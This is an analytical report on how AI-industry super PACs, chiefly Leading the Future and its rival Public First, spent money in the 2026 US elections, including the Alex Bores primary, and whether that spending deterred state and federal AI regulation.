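Politico wrote that the money for Bores "dwarfed" Leading the Future's, which is true if only the AI groups are counted. Adding Bloomberg's $10 million to the $8 million spent against Bores gives about $18 million, roughly what Bores's allies spent. Bores, the AI safety candidate, therefore lost without a large advantage in ad spending.

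### Three readings of the defeat

Adam Kovacevich, the technology trade group head, took the simplest view, that the industry had targeted Bores and Bores had lost. When Bores's supporters described the loss as a kind of victory, he told Politico that "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." He described such spending as partly a message to other politicians. In his account, Leading the Future wanted them to expect an attack if they pushed AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to expect help. He told Rogelberg that Public First had also failed, because it wanted to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

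Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that favours AI regulation, said Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians did not much fear. Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory," because donors had shown they would come to a candidate's aid. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

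Calvin and Carson would probably have claimed success after any close result, so Leading the Future's own response is better evidence. It had spent $8 million and got the result it wanted, yet its election-night statement did not mention Bores. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale, though the source was anonymous and plans can change. Fairshake, by contrast, publicized its role after Porter lost.

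Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it was not "crazy" to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. Lasher supports a moratorium on building data centers, which Bores did not, and Ball thought a moratorium could harm the industry more than anything Bores wanted. It would limit how much computing power companies could add, whereas the RAISE Act mostly requires them to publish plans and report incidents.

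Lasher co-sponsored the same law and drew no AI attack ads, so legislators might conclude that voting for AI safety rules is safe but writing them is dangerous. That would still help the industry, because someone has to write the bill. But some ambitious legislators might accept being attacked, because Bores went from a little-known assemblyman to a near-winner with $18 million behind him. He also kept pressing the issue after he lost. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in September he was urging his party to settle on an AI policy.

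### Why the race cannot show what the ads did

Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in the single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and credited the "backlash" with lifting him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* quotes this without a competing estimate. Bores rose, but so did Lasher, from 6% in Leading the Future's own March poll to 39%. Leading candidates usually gain as undecided voters choose and weaker candidates fade. Bores also had more than $18 million of advertising supporting him, which could have raised his vote even without a backlash.

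The opposite claim, that the ads beat Bores, has the same weakness. Lasher was already the favourite in March, when the network had spent less than a quarter of its eventual total. Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg backed him. Bores would have won if a little over 2% of voters had switched to him from Lasher. Several million dollars of negative ads could have moved that many voters in a primary, but so could Nadler's endorsement or Bloomberg's money.

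It is also unclear what would have happened without the attack. Leading the Future would not have spent its $8 million, but most of the money for Bores would probably not have come either, because donors gave it largely in response. The attack helped Bores if the supportive ads gained him more votes than the hostile ads lost him, but if they gained him fewer, it may have lost him the seat. Finding out which happened would require comparing many similar races, some with an attack and some without.

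### OpenAI and Leading the Future

The campaign caused trouble inside OpenAI, the company most closely associated with it. In May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to explain the company's relationship with Leading the Future. On June 1, three weeks before the primary, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that Greg and Anna Brockman had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct the network or have "visibility into their operations." It also criticised astroturfing, or faking grassroots support.

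Carson credited pressure from Public First for the statement. The timing fits the employees' complaints at least as well.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputed OpenAI's account. Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, had texted the newsletter on May 3 that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them." He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Leading the Future's two leaders. People in AI policy also believed that Lehane had picked one of those leaders, Josh Vlasto, and neither organisation denied it when asked.

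OpenAI replied that neither it nor the Brockmans had ever donated to Build American AI. Leading the Future said it had never received money from OpenAI and that Vlasto and Zac Moffatt made all the decisions. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for the Brockmans, whose money could have reached him through the super PAC. If so, the denials about funding are accurate, but they don't explain why Leamer thought the funders had a say or how much Lehane shaped the network at the start. OpenAI says only that Lehane was consulted then and has no role now.

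Days after the statement, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had been running anonymous fake accounts on X for it, a practice close to the astroturfing OpenAI had just condemned. Around the same time, Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act while still spending against its author. By then Hochul had negotiated a weaker version of the act, which OpenAI was citing as a possible model for federal law. Andreessen Horowitz, the other main source of money, had long opposed state AI laws, so the network's two largest sets of donors no longer fully agreed on AI regulation.

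Seven OpenAI employees went further and together gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up partly to counter Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that, and another $200,000 to Dream NYC. Guardrails Alliance hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections, but by June 30 it had raised $741,778, about 1% of what Leading the Future's lead super PAC had taken in.

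The industry network's own fundraising had slowed by then. Its lead super PAC raised only about $300,000 from April to June, when the fight over Bores was most expensive. The Brockmans had promised the wider effort $50 million and had given the super PAC half of that. They gave it nothing more in those three months, though they may have planned to pay the rest later.

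## What the 2026 elections and legislation show about deterrence

Leading the Future had enough money left after the Bores race to attack other supporters of AI regulation. Its lead super PAC held $31.5 million on June 30, after sending $10 million to each of its party arms that spring, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million combined. But Leading the Future attacked nobody else as heavily as it had attacked Bores, and in the general election it mostly supported candidates who were likely to win anyway.

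### How the network spent the rest

By July 9, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Two had yet to face voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. The network had spent a little over $24 million on primaries by the end of June. About $8 million of that went against Bores, so it spent an average of less than $600,000 on each candidate it supported. Public First, a rival network, backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores lost. Both networks probably won so often because they tended to back candidates who were already favoured to win.

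In late October Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, but that total includes primaries, where most of the money went to races that were in doubt. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same analysis, puts the industry network's general-election spending at $7.4 million by October 26. Competitive races received 31% of that, all of it to help Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican.

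Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on Graham (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Molly White of Citation Needed puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million, including Graham's primary runoff, so some of the spending probably came before the general election (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). The network spent a total of about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

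Observers told Sledge that the AI networks had pulled back because they had underestimated public hostility. Leading the Future did not give him a reason. Saving money also fits the Fairshake strategy, since an unspent fund can still frighten people, but only if they expect it to be spent.

Leading the Future's donors were giving politicians reasons to doubt that more money would come. Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) argued that AI donors were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped. In a poll that supports this argument, about three-quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate with AI super PAC backing.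 However, the poll was commissioned by Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against such money, and most voters never learn who paid for an ad.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In his fuller remarks, from a Politico interview that ИноСМИ published in Russian as *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), he doubted that political spending would make people like AI more. Deterrence is a different aim, and Fairshake never made crypto popular or needed to. Still, lawmakers have less reason to expect more of this spending when the head of the company most associated with the network calls it a failure.

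The network also made its spending harder to trace. It paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC in May that this hid which consultants and advertisers did the work. Leading the Future says its practices are legal, and the FEC lacks the quorum to rule on the complaint. A lawyer at the watchdog suggested that the vendors wanted to stay anonymous. If so, that would be another sign that working for the network had become embarrassing.

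### What a win rate leaves out

Fairshake's 2026 results show that a high win rate can mean little. Its spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. If it had lost all 18, its win rate would still have been about 80%. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to help candidates who lost.

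White's tracker, *Election results*, shows a similar pattern for primaries. Crypto and AI groups together got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but only 72% of their money was spent on the winning side. They spent more per race where they were less sure of winning. Leading the Future's 25 primary wins need the same comparison of seats won with money spent before anyone can credit them to its ads.

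| | Fairshake, 2024 | Fairshake, 2026 | Leading the Future, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on races | $133.0 million | $154.5 million | Over $24 million on primaries by June 30; about $10 million on the general election |
| Win rate | 91%, by its own account | 92%, by its own account | 25 of 26 decided primaries by July 9 |
| Most expensive target | Sherrod Brown, who lost | Brown, who won | Alex Bores, who lost |
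| Money spent in that race | $40.1 million | Over $64 million, from all crypto groups | $8.2 million |
| Party that won Congress | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats |

### Brown's return to the Senate

Brown ran against the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, in a special election for JD Vance's former Ohio Senate seat. Crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him, nearly five times what they spent on any other race. After Brown's defeat in 2024, Fairshake had said he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts." Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career," but two years later Brown had resumed his.

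Fairshake also failed to protect an important ally. Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost despite $1.9 million in crypto support. White concludes that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear the network.

That may be right, but Brown's win is weaker evidence for it than it looks. He lost in 2024, a good year for Republicans, and won in 2026, a good year for Democrats. If the national climate could explain his loss without Fairshake's money, it could also explain his win even if the money still worked.

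The Illinois Senate primary is more damaging to Fairshake. Crypto groups spent $10.3 million trying to defeat Juliana Stratton, and she won the Democratic nomination anyway. A national swing to the Democrats cannot explain her win, because she was running against other Democrats, and negative ads should work best in primaries. But she may have won because she was a strong candidate. Across all competitive primaries and runoffs, crypto groups put $30.8 million of their $48.5 million behind winners. Even after Stratton's win, a House member in a safe seat could still prefer not to have crypto groups spend against them.

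### Other reasons the candidates lost

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. They won Senate races in Texas, Kansas and Iowa as well as South Carolina, so Graham might well have lost without any AI money. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group separate from Leading the Future, supported Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

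Support for AI safeguards didn't protect candidates from the swing either. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. Public First's network spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win the Republican primary in Alabama's 2nd District, but he then lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, even though the district had been redrawn to favour Republicans. The network's clearest success was also a Democratic win. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had sponsored a broad state AI law.

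Anger about data centers is harder to separate from the Democratic swing. Voters approved bans or other restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc (2026), *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Brown called Husted "the face of data centers," and 71% of Ohioans in an October poll supported a temporary ban on building new ones (Trapnell (2026), *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Texas, the winning Democratic candidates for senator and governor both campaigned against the state's treatment of data centers (Ruddock (2026), *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

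Communities that vote on data centers are likely to be the ones with organised opposition, so 40 out of 41 overstates opposition nationally. The measures also concerned land, water and electricity, and a voter could support them without having heard of the RAISE Act. Still, the votes made Leading the Future's support more awkward for its candidates, because the network had campaigned against politicians who wanted to pause data center construction.

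The two networks' ads largely avoided AI policy, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Their opponents were more willing to raise it. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican, in her primary. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, as part of a campaign about candidates' positions on AI, and she lost. Her loss gives future candidates a reason to hesitate before welcoming Leading the Future's help, though one race in a Democratic year doesn't prove that the issue hurt her.

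### Looking for deterrence in legislation

The network could have lost every close race and still succeeded if lawmakers held back from regulating AI. Lawmakers who held back would introduce fewer or weaker bills, avoid the subject in public, or vote against rules they had previously supported.

The number of state bills is a poor test of deterrence on its own, because rising public concern would increase it even if the super PAC's threat stopped some legislators. New York's RAISE Act is more informative. Governor Hochul secured her changes to the act a month after Leading the Future threatened supporters of similar bills. She was facing re-election, so the threat may have influenced her, but the industry's lobbying alone would also explain the changes.

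By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills across both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Daniel Eth had predicted roughly this in 2025, since a few brave sponsors cannot force a vote. However, most bills die this way with no super PAC involved, and CNBC had noted in July that Congress had few working days left. In the week of September 17, the House did pass a bill on how data centers affect energy costs, which voters were already angry about.

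Preemption is the best measure of what the network achieved, since overriding state laws was its main goal. Congress moved steadily away from it:

- In 2025 the House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it.
- In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed federal rules that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).
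- In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- By December Trahan had revised the bill so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws.

Some of this change may be temporary. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, so it may show what Democrats want after winning Congress rather than what Republicans will accept. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told CNBC in July that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do." Even Public First's Brad Carson accepts preemption if the federal rules are comprehensive enough. The version Congress has so far refused is the one the industry supported in 2025, which Representative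 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, described as "preempting with nothing."

### The bills of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised FRONTIER Act as one of three serious bills on advanced AI by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call that "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

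The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of these bills and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

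The RAISE Act's original ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models looks modest compared with these three bills. If Leading the Future wanted to deter members of Congress from proposing such measures, it failed. But members risk little by introducing a bill, and these three appeared around or after an election, when the next one was two years away. Congress has passed none of them, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

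AI incidents may have outweighed any fear the network created among lawmakers. In September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory safety standards, citing AI incidents over the summer and whistleblower accounts (ARI (2026)). One reader of Eth's argument had guessed that AI would become too frightening to leave unregulated, and that may have happened. The super PAC may still have delayed some proposals until the incidents changed what lawmakers were willing to support.

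Weak legislation can also come from ordinary lobbying, which doesn't require lawmakers to fear attack ads. Anthropic, Public First's main funder, circulated its own bill in October that was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Technology executives also had direct access to Trump, and a White House lunch they attended in September produced a voluntary safety agreement with no enforcement. Dayen cites a Public Citizen estimate that the executives at the lunch, their families and their companies had given $227 million to Trump's campaign, committees and favoured projects.

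### Lawmakers who may have held back

Many members of Congress were vocal about AI in the second half of 2026. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. After the midterms, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, predicted that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas."

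Most evidence of politicians' caution comes from people trying to persuade them to act. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* describes Democrats as caught between members who wanted light regulation and voters uneasy about AI. Bores blamed "political influence that is pushing for nothing to happen." A summer opinion article in Common Dreams warned that Democrats might "stay quiet" in the face of lobbying and super PAC money. Eth's report that politicians were asking consultants how to be "pro-AI" is closer to direct evidence, but it is second-hand and dates from 2025. None of these accounts identifies a lawmaker who abandoned a bill because of Leading the Future.

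Even if the threat had worked, few deterred legislators would be identifiable. A legislator who decides against drafting a bill leaves no record, and one who removes a strict clause can say it was unworkable. Admitting to fear of a super PAC would make a legislator look weak to voters and invite more threats. The most outspoken members may also have the least to fear. Schiff and Hawley both won six-year terms in 2024, so neither faces voters again until 2030.

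That difference suggests a way to test whether fear of the network matters. If it does, senators who face re-election in 2028 should be less willing to support strict AI rules than senators of the same party and similar views who don't face voters until 2030 or 2032, and the gap should be wider than it was before August 2025. Researchers had several recorded votes on crypto to study within about a year, but Congress has not yet held a floor vote on any of the three AI bills.
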